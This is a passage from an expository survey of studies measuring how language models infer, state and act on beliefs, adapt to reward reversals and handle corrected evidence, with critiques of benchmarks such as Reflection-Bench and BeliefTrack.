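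In the film results, the distance for the user's type fell from 61 in Llama 3B to 45 in Llama 70B, so the larger model was better at inferring the type. But the distance for the predicted rating rose from 28 to 53, and it was 66 for Qwen 32B. Taken at face value, this means the larger models predicted ratings worse, but I expect firmer best guesses alone would account for some of the rise.

 

Several models predicted the rating more accurately when the prompt told them which type they had themselves judged most likely, though the gains were modest and uneven. This is better evidence that the models left some of their inference unused, because a model already making full use of its inference would have gained nothing from the hint.

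The same gap is clearer in triage. By mid-conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 0.80, yet their error on urgency stayed roughly flat as patients reported more symptoms. As before, stating the inferred style in the prompt helped several mid-sized and large models. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, models often rated urgent cases as emergencies, with error rates on urgent cases between 54% and 95%. The firmness of the models' guesses can't explain these errors, because the guesses were wrong.

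No formula gives the correct belief for a Reddit quarrel, so Samanta and colleagues checked whether the models' verdicts stayed the same when only the poster's style changed. On average they did, but the models' replies varied with the style. The models pushed back against warranted self-blame in 6% to 20% of turns with conceding posters and in at most 5% with other posters. A user who reads the replies could form a different impression of the model's view than a tester who reads the token probabilities.

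### Inferring a belief from choices

Offering a model bets can reveal its beliefs without asking it for a probability. Suppose a bet gains four points if a patient has kidney disease and loses one point if not. A model that maximises its expected score should accept when the probability is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. If the bet gains only two points, the threshold is 33%. A model that accepts the first bet and declines the second seems to put the probability between 20% and 33%. Estimating a belief precisely takes several bets, because a model that accepts both of these could put the probability at 40% or 90%.

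The inference also depends on the model's preferences. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, points out that any behaviour looks rational if one assumes strange enough beliefs and preferences. A model that declines a good bet may doubt the outcome or just be averse to betting. Smolin and Wilder tested this by presenting the same decision as a bet, as a pair of costs for the two kinds of error, and as a plain probability threshold. Weaker models often needed a higher belief to act when the decision was a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

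To exclude some strange explanations, Smolin and Wilder use two conditions from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). The belief should contain all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decisions, and a stronger belief should never make the matching action less likely. Studies of reversals fit learning rates to long runs of choices.

### Training a probe on activations

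A probe is a small program that a tester trains to predict a hidden fact from the model's activations. Sobotka and colleagues used linear probes, which multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose an action, and left the model unchanged.

Sobotka and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed hidden strategy, a three-player poker game with 20 cards, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and the others try to find out who it is. They compared the probes with "verbal" reports, which were token probabilities for some of the hidden facts and numbers the model wrote out for others. The probes were more accurate for four of the five hidden facts, including the opponent's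 strategy and private card. The exception was the secret word, for which they used a cruder method without a trained probe.

To check whether the probe had worked out the answer by itself, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw information in the prompt. This predictor came close to the probe only for the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a tally of past actions. For facts that take more calculation, such as the game's equilibrium, it stayed near chance, so the model must have done some of the calculation.

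The comparison still gives the probes an advantage. For the repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues trained the probes on 65% of the 4,000 games they collected, while the verbal reports got no training. If a model's reports were wrong in a consistent way, a small correction trained on the same games might have narrowed the gap. Probes also need open weights and thousands of episodes with known answers. A probe trained on ordinary episodes may be unreliable on surprising ones, so a tester should check its accuracy on those separately.

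The probes could also test how the model updates its beliefs. In one game, the opponent is one of two types. The first plays A 28% of the time, and the second plays A 63% of the time. If the opponent plays A, the odds of the second type should rise by a factor of 2.25, which takes a 50% belief to 69%. A model that moves only to 60% has multiplied the odds by 1.5, which is half the correct update on a logarithmic scale.

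Sobotka and colleagues compared actual and correct updates on that scale by correlation and by slope. The correlation, which *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced as the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, shows whether stronger evidence produces larger updates. The slope shows whether the updates are the right size. A model that always moved half as far as it should would have a perfect correlation but a slope of 0.5, so a tester needs both measures.

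In the early rounds, the internal beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B moved by about the right amount. Later the slope fell below one, meaning the model revised its beliefs too little. Across the models, the correlation for internal beliefs dropped to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated games and by the third turn of the other two. Part of that drop could be measurement error, because misreading a 99% belief by half a percentage point produces an apparent change almost as large as the whole update in the example above. But random errors of this kind would not lower the slope in the repeated games, where the correct update is known exactly, so the falling slope is stronger evidence than the falling correlation.

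The poker study described earlier, *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found that the same model made the opposite error, with updates that were far too large. The study calls this "belief inertia", a slightly confusing term, meaning that the updates were nearly the same size whatever the evidence. The two studies used different games and methods, so it's unclear which explains the difference.

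### Acting against the belief

Pal and colleagues asked their seven models to estimate the probabilities of events in 366 open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, then let them bet up to $100 at the market's odds. A model that gives an event a 60% chance when the market price implies 45% should bet on it. The models bet on the side their own beliefs favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. In a control with a fair coin at unfair odds, all except Gemma 2 9B always picked the right side, so the models mostly understood the task.

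Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the gap. The sample prompt for the Metaculus bets illustrates the betting rule only with a bet on "yes", while the coin prompt illustrates both sides, so models that imitated the example would have bet on "yes" too often. The models could also reason again before betting and may have arrived at a different belief. The market price is less of a problem, because although it is evidence and a sensible model might move its belief towards it, moving part of the way would not change which side it should bet on.

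Sobotka and colleagues found that in about 95% of the repeated games, the best action for the belief identified by the probe would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play, and acting on the belief identified by the probe would have covered 96% of the rest. But the model had to answer with a single letter, so this result is about play without written reasoning.

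A belief that a probe can find may also have little influence on the model's action. When Sobotka and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction the probe had learned, the model's play in the repeated games moved the way the new belief implied in only about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. Models can also play well when probes read their beliefs poorly. When the models had to work out the opponent's type from the payoffs, the probes were least accurate, yet the larger models chose the best action more often than in the easier versions. Good play is therefore weak evidence that the model has worked out the hidden fact.

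The same gap appears when a model can decline to answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was often informative, but that they kept answering under heavy penalties and lost far more points than they would have if they had acted on that confidence.

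Newer models seem to do better. Smolin and Wilder found that the strength of belief GPT-5.6 Terra needed before acting was close to the threshold in its instructions, much closer than for Gemma 3 4B or Qwen3 32B. In the games, the gap largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini with two actions but reopened with three. Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions without feedback, so their result doesn't show that a model's actions change in line with its beliefs after a surprise.

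### Choosing the readings

The best reading depends on the question.

| What the tester wants to know | Main reading | Check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Did the belief move by the right amount? | Stated probability | Token probabilities, with rotated options that are ranges of probability |
| Will the model now act differently? | Choices | Stated probability |
| Does the model hold information that it doesn't report? | Probe | Stated probability, with a correction trained on the same episodes |

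The choice of how to measure a model's confidence can reverse a conclusion. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models were more likely to keep the answers they were more confident in. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions, the correlation between confidence and keeping an answer was 0.64 when they measured confidence by repeated sampling, but −0.89 when they used token probabilities. The negative correlation would mean that the model gave up its most confident answers most readily.

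Recording both the model's stated probability and its choice can also show where a failure occurs. After three losses on the left slot machine, the correct belief is 23% and the model should switch. If it states 23% but keeps pulling the left lever, it has revised its belief correctly but failed to act on it, which a test of probabilities alone would miss. If it states 80% but switches, it may be following a crude rule, such as dropping any option that loses, and a tester who recorded only choices would pass it.

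## Changing which choice is rewarded without warning

In a reversal test, the model learns from its choices that one option is rewarded more often, and then the experimenter swaps the reward rates without telling it. Psychologists have used tests like this on people for decades. They suit language models because a program can run hundreds of games and score every choice.

### One reversal, step by step

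Reflection-Bench uses the simplest version, a game with a left arm and a right arm, like two slot machines.

1. The model picks an arm.
2. The program pays 1 or 0. The better arm pays with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2.
3. The model reads the result and picks again, with all its earlier picks and results still in the transcript.
4. After trial 20 of 40, the program swaps the two probabilities and says nothing.
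5. The tester compares the picks before and after the swap.

The simplest measure is perseveration, the number of trials for which the model keeps choosing the previously best arm after the reversal. Two other measures describe how the model reacts to single results. The win-stay rate is the share of wins after which it repeats its choice, and the lose-shift rate is the share of losses after which it switches arms.

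Li and colleagues told the models to maximise their reward but not that the rates might change, which makes perseveration hard to judge. Suppose a player knows the two rates and assumes that they never swap. After 20 pulls on the better arm, it has seen about 16 wins and 4 losses. Each result shifts the odds by a factor of four, as with the slot machines earlier, so the odds in favour of that arm are about 4 to the power of 12. After the swap, the arm loses about as often as it used to win, so the player needs about 20 more pulls to get back to even odds, and by then the game is over. This player never switches, even though it follows Bayes' rule throughout, because it wrongly assumes that the rates are fixed, and nothing in the prompt contradicts that assumption.

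### What simple strategies win

A player can win half the trials without understanding the task. One who settles on the better arm and never switches wins 80% of trials in the first half and 20% in the second, or 50% overall. A player who chooses by flipping a coin also wins 50%.

Win-stay, lose-shift is the rule of repeating a choice that was rewarded and dropping one that was not. On the better arm, this player wins and stays with probability 0.8. On the worse arm, it loses and moves to the better one, also with probability 0.8. Wherever it is now, it has an 80% chance of being on the better arm next time, so in the long run it wins

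0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

or 68% of trials. A player who always knew the better arm would win 80%. The rule also recovers from a reversal almost at once, persevering for one trial on average. It does all this by looking at the last result only. A model that wins 68% and switches promptly may therefore hold no belief about the reward rates at all.

### A score that favours the wrong player

Li and colleagues score the game by treating the model's choices as its beliefs. They take the share of the last five picks that went to an arm as the model's estimate of that arm's reward probability, and compare it with the true probability:

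Score = (1 − MAE / maximum MAE) × 100

MAE is the mean absolute error between the player's share of left picks and the probability that the left arm pays. A player who is certain that the left arm pays 80% of the time should pick it every time, but the formula then counts an error of 0.2 on every trial. A player who picks left 80% of the time has no error but wins less money.

The paper doesn't define the maximum MAE, so the scores below assume it is 0.8, the largest error possible on a single trial. They also leave out the first few trials after the swap, when the five-pick average mixes old and new choices.

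| Player | Wins | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better arm | 80% | 0.20 | 75 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 68% | 0.13 | 84 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.31 | 61 |
| Never switches | 50% | 0.50 | 38 |

A different maximum would change the scores but not their order. Li and colleagues report an average of 56 for random players, which doesn't match a maximum of either 0.8 or 1, so their code probably does something the formula leaves out. Win-stay, lose-shift has some error because five picks don't always split four to one.

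The top of Li and colleagues' ranking is therefore weak evidence of which models adapted best. Qwen 2.5 32B came first with 78.86, ahead of o1-preview at 74.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the benchmark overall, scored between 58 and 66 depending on the answer format. Li and colleagues observed that most models used a strategy like win-stay, lose-shift, which the formula favours.

Very low scores are easier to interpret, because a player who never switches scores very low under any version of the formula. Five combinations of model and answer format scored below 50, and in all five the model's choices stayed rigid after trial 20. They came from o1-mini (twice), QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 7B, so the problem was not confined to the smallest model. It also varied with the answer format. QwQ scored 45 when it had to answer directly and 70 when it could write freely, whereas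 DeepSeek-V3 scored 49 when told to think step by step and 71 when answering directly. Each combination was run only twice, so some of this could be due to chance.

Centaur, the model trained to predict people's choices, was also poor at switching its choices when the rewards changed. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), it played a game in which the rewards were certain and swapped between options once. Its choices shifted only weakly after the swap, and the shift varied widely between runs. In some runs it always picked the option that was no longer rewarded. The study also found that a crude rule based on repeating choices could predict people's behaviour in this task reasonably well. A model can therefore learn to predict human choices without learning to switch its own when the rewards change.

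### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

The Wisconsin card sorting test replaces the two arms with rules. The model is shown four cards and then a fifth, such as "triangle green 4". It has to say which of the four matches the fifth, and learns only whether it was right. The correct match depends on a hidden rule that changes without notice. If the rule is colour, the answer is the green card, and if it is shape, the answer is the triangle.

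The feedback is free of noise, so the best possible performance can be calculated. After a change, a perfect player makes one unavoidable error, which eliminates the old rule. Two rules remain, and half the time the player tries the wrong one first. Assuming each card separates the three rules, the player makes 1.5 errors on average, or about 88% correct in a block of 12 trials.

In Reflection-Bench, the 2024 models did this well only when the rule was shape.

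| Trials | Rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Shape | 80% |
| 13–24 | Colour | 44% |
| 25–36 | Number | 26% |
| 37–48 | Shape | 76% |
| 49–60 | Colour | 47% |
| 61–72 | Number | 45% |

Li and colleagues call this a "shape sink", because models went back to sorting by shape regardless of the feedback. The 76% in the fourth block may not be a recovery, since a model that had never stopped sorting by shape would also do well there. Even o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tied for the best score at 81%, got markedly worse in the third block. Claude's score fell to 48% when it had to answer directly, without reasoning first.

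It's unclear why the models favored shape. They may have been perseverating, since shape was the first rule they learned, but shape was also the first feature in every card's description. Changing the order of the rules while keeping the descriptions the same would separate these explanations.

The number blocks may also be faulty. The prompt printed in the paper lists the four cards as "triangle red 1", "cross green 2", "circle yellow 1" and "star blue 4". Two of these have a 1 and none has a 3. The list could be a misprint, but if the models saw it, a test card with a 3 had no right answer under the number rule and a card with a 1 had two, which would help explain the 26%. The paper also gives the average random player a score of 62%, although someone guessing among four cards should be right about a quarter of the time.

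Newer models do much better. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) gave a similar test to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and to 11 people. The rule changed after five correct answers in a row, and the score for each rule was five divided by the number of guesses needed to reach that point. On text versions of the test, the best models matched or exceeded the human range. People averaged 0.78 without a record of past moves and 0.84 with one. A player who eliminated rules perfectly but didn't anticipate changes would average about 0.79, so people with a record may have noticed that the rule always changed after five correct answers and switched in advance.

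Haznitrama and colleagues also separate two kinds of error that an accuracy score combines. A perseverative response returns to a rule that the feedback has already excluded. A failure to maintain set is an error made after the player has found the right rule, which they define as giving three correct answers in a row. Weaker models that had to read the cards from images made most of their errors after finding the right rule, either drifting away from it or going back to one they had already seen fail. Counting every error after a rule change as perseveration would confuse this problem with holding on to an old belief. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), however, perseverative errors outnumbered the others in every version of the card test.

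### Reversals on a fixed schedule

The meta-bandit task tests whether a model can learn to predict when reversals happen. It again has two arms, but one always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and they swap every two trials for 20 blocks. Each result reveals which arm was rewarded, so after a few blocks the transcript shows that the rewarded arm repeats in the order left, left, right, right. A player who spots this pattern can win every trial from then on.

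The win-stay, lose-shift strategy wins exactly half the time here, no better than choosing at random. It loses the first trial of each two-trial block, switches, wins the second, stays, and loses again when the arms swap. With swaps every four trials, the benchmark's harder setting, it would win 75% of the time.

None of the 16 models found the two-trial pattern in any format. Most played win-stay, lose-shift, and the rest made irregular errors. This is good evidence that these 2024 models were reacting to the latest result rather than modelling the sequence, because no noise hid the pattern and they could see the whole record. The models were told that one arm was rewarding "each time", but not that the rewarding arm followed a schedule. A useful follow-up would be to ask the same models to continue a written list of left, left, right, right. If they could, it would mean they failed the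 original task because they didn't think to look for a pattern.

### Three newer models over 250 trials

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) ran a longer test on DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*. Each time the model visits one of two planets, E or V, it wins or loses 100 gold coins. Unlike in Reflection-Bench, the prompt warns that the better planet may change several times and that even the better planet sometimes loses. The model has to answer with a single letter, so the results show how it chooses without written reasoning.

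The game has three hidden states: planet E wins 80% of the time and planet V 20%, the reverse, or both win 50%. The state changes once at least seven of the last ten choices match a target, or after 16 trials if that doesn't happen. The target is the better planet or, in a tie, the planet that was worse before. In the fixed schedule, the states repeat in the same order (E better, tie, V better). In the random schedule, the next state is either of the other two with equal probability. Each model played 200 games of 250 trials on each schedule.

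| Player | Schedule | Lose-shift rate | Perseveration (trials) | Regret (coins) | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 0.035 | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 0.038 | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 0.235 | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 0.210 | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 0.241 | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 0.209 | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
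| Humans | Earlier study | 0.495 | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

Regret is the expected loss from choosing the worse planet, summed over up to 20 trials after a change. Each wrong choice adds 60 coins, so DeepSeek's regret of 812 means it chose wrongly on between 13 and 14 trials before the state changed again. All three models had win-stay rates above 93%, meaning they almost always repeated a choice after it succeeded, but they rarely switched after a choice failed.

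On the random schedule, Gemini won 136 trials and the humans won 137. Gemini also had slightly less regret, but it persevered for ten trials, compared with three for the humans. Winnings alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the two adapted equally well.

Winnings are a weak measure here partly because good and bad play earn similar totals. The two planets' chances always add up to 100%, so a coin flip wins 125 trials on average. A player who always knew the state would win only roughly 170, since the state changes as soon as a player is doing well. Win-stay, lose-shift would win about 145 under these rules, more than any of the models did. DeepSeek won 84, far fewer than the coin flip. On the fixed cycle, it seems to have switched so late that it was usually on the wrong planet by the time it settled.

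The human figures are only a rough guide, because Wang and colleagues took them from "Task 2" of an earlier study and don't describe how closely its rules matched those of their own test.

The perseveration figures also need care. A state lasts at most 16 trials, but DeepSeek's averages are 19.6 and 27.4, so the count must continue into later states, where the old choice may be correct again. On the random schedule, a tie can also come between two states in which the same planet is better. Staying with that planet then counts as perseveration under the printed definition, although it's the right choice. This should happen in a quarter of the stretches that Wang and colleagues measure on the random schedule and never on the fixed one.

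Wang and colleagues found that the random schedule increased perseveration but reduced regret and raised winnings, and they infer that unpredictability makes the models more committed to their choices. But the definition of perseveration could produce the same pattern in a model that hadn't changed. The difference between the models and the humans is harder to dismiss, because it is large on both schedules and the lose-shift rates are consistent with it.

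### How often should a loss change the choice?

A low lose-shift rate is not necessarily an error. With reward rates of 80% and 20%, the better option still loses one time in five, and a player who is confident in that option should ignore most of those losses. As in the slot machine example, the right response depends on how firm the belief was and how often the rates swap.

Suppose a player knows the two rates and their 5% chance of swapping before each pull. If it computes its belief exactly and always picks the arm more likely to be better, it will shift after roughly 40% of its losses. By that standard, win-stay, lose-shift overreacts by shifting after every loss, and the humans, who shift after 50% of losses, do so slightly too often. Gemini and GPT-5.2 shift after 21% to 24% of losses, about half as often as they should, and DeepSeek hardly responds to losses. The comparison is loose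 because states in Wang and colleagues' game changed more often and included ties, but more frequent changes would make the models' low rates harder to justify.

If the reward rates never change, the ideal lose-shift rate falls towards zero as the player learns, and if the options are equally good, no choice is better than another. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), an earlier study by the same three researchers, includes a game in which both options give a reward 25% of the time. At strict sampling settings, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 scored between 0.90 and 0.97 on its measure of stubbornness, while people split their choices about evenly. The models still collected about 25 rewards in 100 trials, as any player would. Only a reversal could show whether they would abandon their stubbornness when it reduced their rewards.

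### Learning rates and the option not chosen

To find out why the models persevered, Wang and colleagues fitted simple learning models to the choices. These are small formulas that keep a running value for each option and update it after every result:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The outcome is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the part in brackets is the prediction error. Psychologists use such formulas to describe people's choices, and *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) found that they also described the choices of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral well. Wang and colleagues allow one learning rate for wins and another for losses. Another parameter, the inverse temperature, sets how strictly the player picks the option with the higher value. At zero the player chooses at random, and at high values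 it almost always picks the higher-valued option, even when the difference is small.

| Player (fixed schedule) | Learning rate, wins | Learning rate, losses | Inverse temperature | Updating of the unchosen option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 3.3 | 0.55 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.25 | 0.26 | 7.4 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 5.9 | 0.88 |
| Humans | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 0.40 |

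Suppose a planet has a value of 0.6 and then loses, giving a prediction error of −1.6. The value drops to 0.56 with DeepSeek's learning rate for losses, to 0.18 with Gemini's, and to −0.61 with the humans'. DeepSeek persevered because it learned very little from losses. Gemini learned as much from losses as from wins, but its inverse temperature is so high that it strongly favors a planet with even a slightly higher value. If the other planet has a value of zero, Gemini still returns to the first one about 80% of the time, while the humans do so about 30% of the time. The same rigid behavior can therefore have different causes, and telling a model to pay more attention to losses might help DeepSeek more than Gemini.

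The last column comes from a second version of the formula, which also updates the option the player did not choose, as though it had produced the opposite result. At 0.85, a win on E moves the value of V towards −1, the value of a loss, at 85% of the learning rate for wins. At zero, a result on E does not change the value of V. Wang and colleagues interpret high values as a kind of confirmation bias, because each success further lowers the value of the alternative, which the player later has to undo.

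This interpretation is doubtful. In two of the three states the planets are opposites, so a win on E is evidence against V, and a player who understood the game would use it. The updating also works in the other direction, so a loss on E raises the value of V and makes a switch more likely. A high number could therefore reflect a better grasp of the game. It also doesn't show that a model could say what the result on the other planet would have been, because the number only summarises the model's choices.

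Wang and colleagues acknowledge a more general weakness in the fits. The formulas contain no hidden states, so they can only represent a player who suddenly realises that the planets have swapped as one with a very high learning rate. This may explain the humans' rate of 0.94, which, taken literally, would mean that they forgot almost everything before the latest win.

### Can one error change every answer?

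In a reversal with two options, a player who realises that the situation has changed looks the same as one who merely gives up on a losing choice. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) separates the two by reversing several associations at once. The player learns whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq". All four correct answers then flip without warning. After one error on "baf", a player who understands that the answers flip together should also change its answer to "teq" before seeing any new feedback about that word, while a player who learns word by word will get "teq" wrong too.

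Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the player beat chance on the first new word after the switch cue. Only 16% of sessions with open models passed, though larger models passed more often. On average, the open models got that word right 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Proprietary models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed more often than open models but less often than people. After the researchers trained the open models on other sessions of the same task, 76% of sessions passed, so the original 16% reflects how the models tended to handle an unfamiliar record more than a fixed limit.

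The comparison favors people, because Zeng and Wang excluded the 17 of 58 participants whose overall accuracy was below 80%, while model sessions needed only above-chance accuracy just before the switches. Unlike people, the open models were also never shown their own mistakes, because the transcript recorded the correct response to each word in place of the model's wrong one. They had to detect the change from the recorded responses.

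### Reversals in newer agents

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted the test for software agents, which are models that can run tools. The agent schedules meetings using three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group works at any time, and which one works changes without warning. At the later changes, Ye copied the session and let one copy continue without the change to show how the agent would have behaved anyway.

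After the working group switched back to an earlier one, GPT-5.5 sent only 52% of its tool calls to the right group. The switch didn't cause this, because the figure was also 52% in the control copy, where nothing had changed. GPT-5.5 was calling several groups at once in case one failed, and it completed all its tasks after the switch. Without the control, its low share of correct calls could be mistaken for perseveration. The switch did hurt DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose share of correct calls was 86% without a change and 53% with one, and whose task completion rate fell from 94% to 75%.

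Ye then instructed the models to reuse the last tool that worked and to change groups after a failure, a strategy known as win-stay, lose-shift. On Ye's measure, which multiplies the shares of correct calls after each change, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek from 0.38 to 0.74. Two weaker models, MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, barely improved. The instruction suits this task because a tool from the wrong group always fails, so one failure is enough to show that the group is wrong. With noisy rewards, the same instruction would make a model change groups too readily.

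The most recent models still tend to do worse when a rule changes without warning, though not all of them do. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had eight models work out a hidden rule for choosing among four actions in scenarios such as healthcare or cybersecurity. Partway through, one factor in the rule was replaced and the effect of another was reversed. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol 62 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 53. When the rule stayed the same, scores were 6 points higher on average and almost 15 points higher for DeepSeek, but GPT-6 Sol's score was nearly the same.

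DeepSeek fell behind even though it repeated more of its earlier experiments after the change than any other model. It repeated 16 on average, over twice as many as GPT-6 Sol. The models also had to describe the rule before and after the change, and GPT-6 Sol scored only 48% for identifying what had changed. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in its first description, since a model that has the old rule wrong can't correctly report how the new one differs.

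## Correcting or withdrawing evidence during a task

In a reversal test, the world changes but the earlier results remain true. An environment can also report that an earlier result was wrong or no longer counts. The model then has to work out which of its conclusions depended on that result.

Suppose a program has secretly picked 4 from the numbers 1 to 4. The model asks whether the number is greater than 2. The program answers yes, which leaves 3 and 4. The model then asks whether the number is odd, and the program wrongly answers yes, which leaves only 3. One turn later, the program corrects its second answer to no. The model should now drop 3 and bring back 4. It should still rule out 1 and 2, because that deduction didn't depend on the wrong answer.

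A model under-revises if it still answers 3. It over-revises if it discards the first answer along with the second and starts again from "not odd", which leaves both 2 and 4. As in the earlier lamp example, the model has to work through the answers again, because its old conclusion doesn't include the reason for excluding 4.

### One false answer per game

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a number game like this one to illustrate a benchmark of 474 games, each with five levels of difficulty. Each game has a hidden set, sequence, tree or graph. The model starts with only the rules, asks queries in a fixed format, and submits an answer when it is ready. In the correction test, the program gives a false answer to the model's second query and corrects it on the next turn.

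| Model | Success, normal game | Success, one answer corrected | Success, irrelevant text added | Average turns in games won (normal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 74.2% | 57.6% | 70.3% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 36.7% | 42.8% | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 36.0% | 40.3% | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5% | 40.2% | 44.2% | 13.6 |

All four models did worse when they had to handle a correction. Irrelevant text lowered their performance only a quarter to a half as much, and leaving another finished game in the transcript didn't lower it, so extra text can't explain most of the drop.

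Fan and colleagues conclude that models often fail to update their reasoning when evidence changes, but some of the losses may have happened simply because models answered before the correction arrived. Submitting an answer ends the game. In the number game, even a perfect reasoner would submit 3 right after the false answer and lose before receiving the correction. Models that finish quickly are most exposed to this, and in the table, the fewer turns a model usually needed, the more it lost. Four models are too few to confirm this explanation, however, and many of the larger games can't be solved from two answers, so early submission probably doesn't explain the whole drop. A tester could exclude this effect by counting only games in which the model received the correction.

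Fan and colleagues call this test "counterfactual revision", which is misleading. The program replaces a false observation with a true one, so the test measures how models handle corrected evidence. It includes no questions about what would have happened with a different query or a different hidden number.

A second experiment on the same games tested whether models can identify which observations their answer depends on. Fan and colleagues gave the models the answers to every possible query, asked them which were unnecessary, deleted those, and had the models solve the game again. Gemini-3.1-pro discarded 83% of the answers, and its success rate fell from 71% to 49%. DeepSeek-3.2 discarded 65%, and its success rate fell from 42% to 18%.

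These drops may exaggerate the weakness. Suppose a model in the number game has been told that the number is greater than 2, is not odd, and equals 4. The third answer makes the other two unnecessary, and the first two together make the third unnecessary. A model that considered each answer separately could correctly label all three unnecessary, and the tester would then delete them all.

### Asking for every remaining possibility

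Fan and colleagues score only the final answer, so their results don't show whether models that failed kept the false answer or discarded too much. BeliefTrack, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues published in May 2026, gives more detail because after each turn the model lists every hypothesis that still fits the evidence, and a program checks the list.

The benchmark has two tasks. In rule discovery, the model sees triples of numbers marked YES or NO and has to work out which rules on a list are consistent with the marks. In circuit diagnosis, it reads meters on a simulated circuit with exactly one fault and lists the faults that fit the readings. The sample circuit has a battery, a switch and four resistors, with eleven possible faults.

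One correction in the sample prompts changes the mark for the triple (0, 4, −9) from NO to YES. Six of the ten rules on the list, including "ascending order" and "sum greater than 10", predict NO for this triple, and the other four predict YES. If this triple were the only evidence, the correction would exclude the six rules the model had kept and restore the four it had excluded.

Xu and colleagues count three kinds of failure. A "failed stay" is a wrong list after redundant evidence, which leaves the correct list unchanged. A "failed update" is a wrong list after a correction that changes the correct list. A "failed isolation" occurs when the model gives the right list from the evidence alone but a wrong one once the prompt adds irrelevant remarks. The remarks praise a wrong hypothesis, assert it with great confidence, or put the model under time pressure.

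The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, failed before and after attempts to improve it. An item counts as failed if any of three runs fails, so the rates are higher than for a single run.

| Task and failure | Original model | With belief-tracking prompt | Trained on rules | Trained on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: failed stay | 47% | 49% | 6% | 31% |
| Rules: failed update | 60% | 69% | 8% | 34% |
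| Rules: failed isolation | 84% | 81% | 19% | 42% |
| Circuits: failed stay | 43% | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Circuits: failed update | 63% | 63% | 21% | 16% |
| Circuits: failed isolation | 95% | 81% | 35% | 16% |

The older Qwen2.5-7B failed 97% to 99% of the time on all six measures. Larger models did better but still made many mistakes. In a pilot with 135 rule-discovery examples that included irrelevant remarks, the error rate was 20% for GPT-5.2, 32% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 47% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

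The rates for staying and updating don't measure belief revision alone. By the published definitions, a model counts as failing to update if its list is wrong after the correction, even if the list was already wrong before. A model that can't apply ten rules to a triple will therefore fail every time, however it handles corrections. Counting only the cases in which the model had the right list just before the correction would solve this. The isolation rate already has a similar safeguard, since it requires success on the same evidence without the remarks, though for Qwen3.5-9B it is based on only 43 items per task.

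One published transcript shows how hard it can be to identify why a model failed. The current through resistor R4 was zero, which left four possible faults: a dead battery, an open switch, a break in R3 and a break in R4. A reading of zero voltage across R4 then ruled out the break in R4. When a correction replaced that reading with a positive voltage, only the break in R4 fitted. The model answered that R3 was broken. In its reasoning, it had misread the reference table in the prompt, which lists a positive voltage for a break in R4. Xu and colleagues present the case as a gap between what the model had worked out and what it answered, but the misreading accounts for at least part of the error.

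### Training works better than telling

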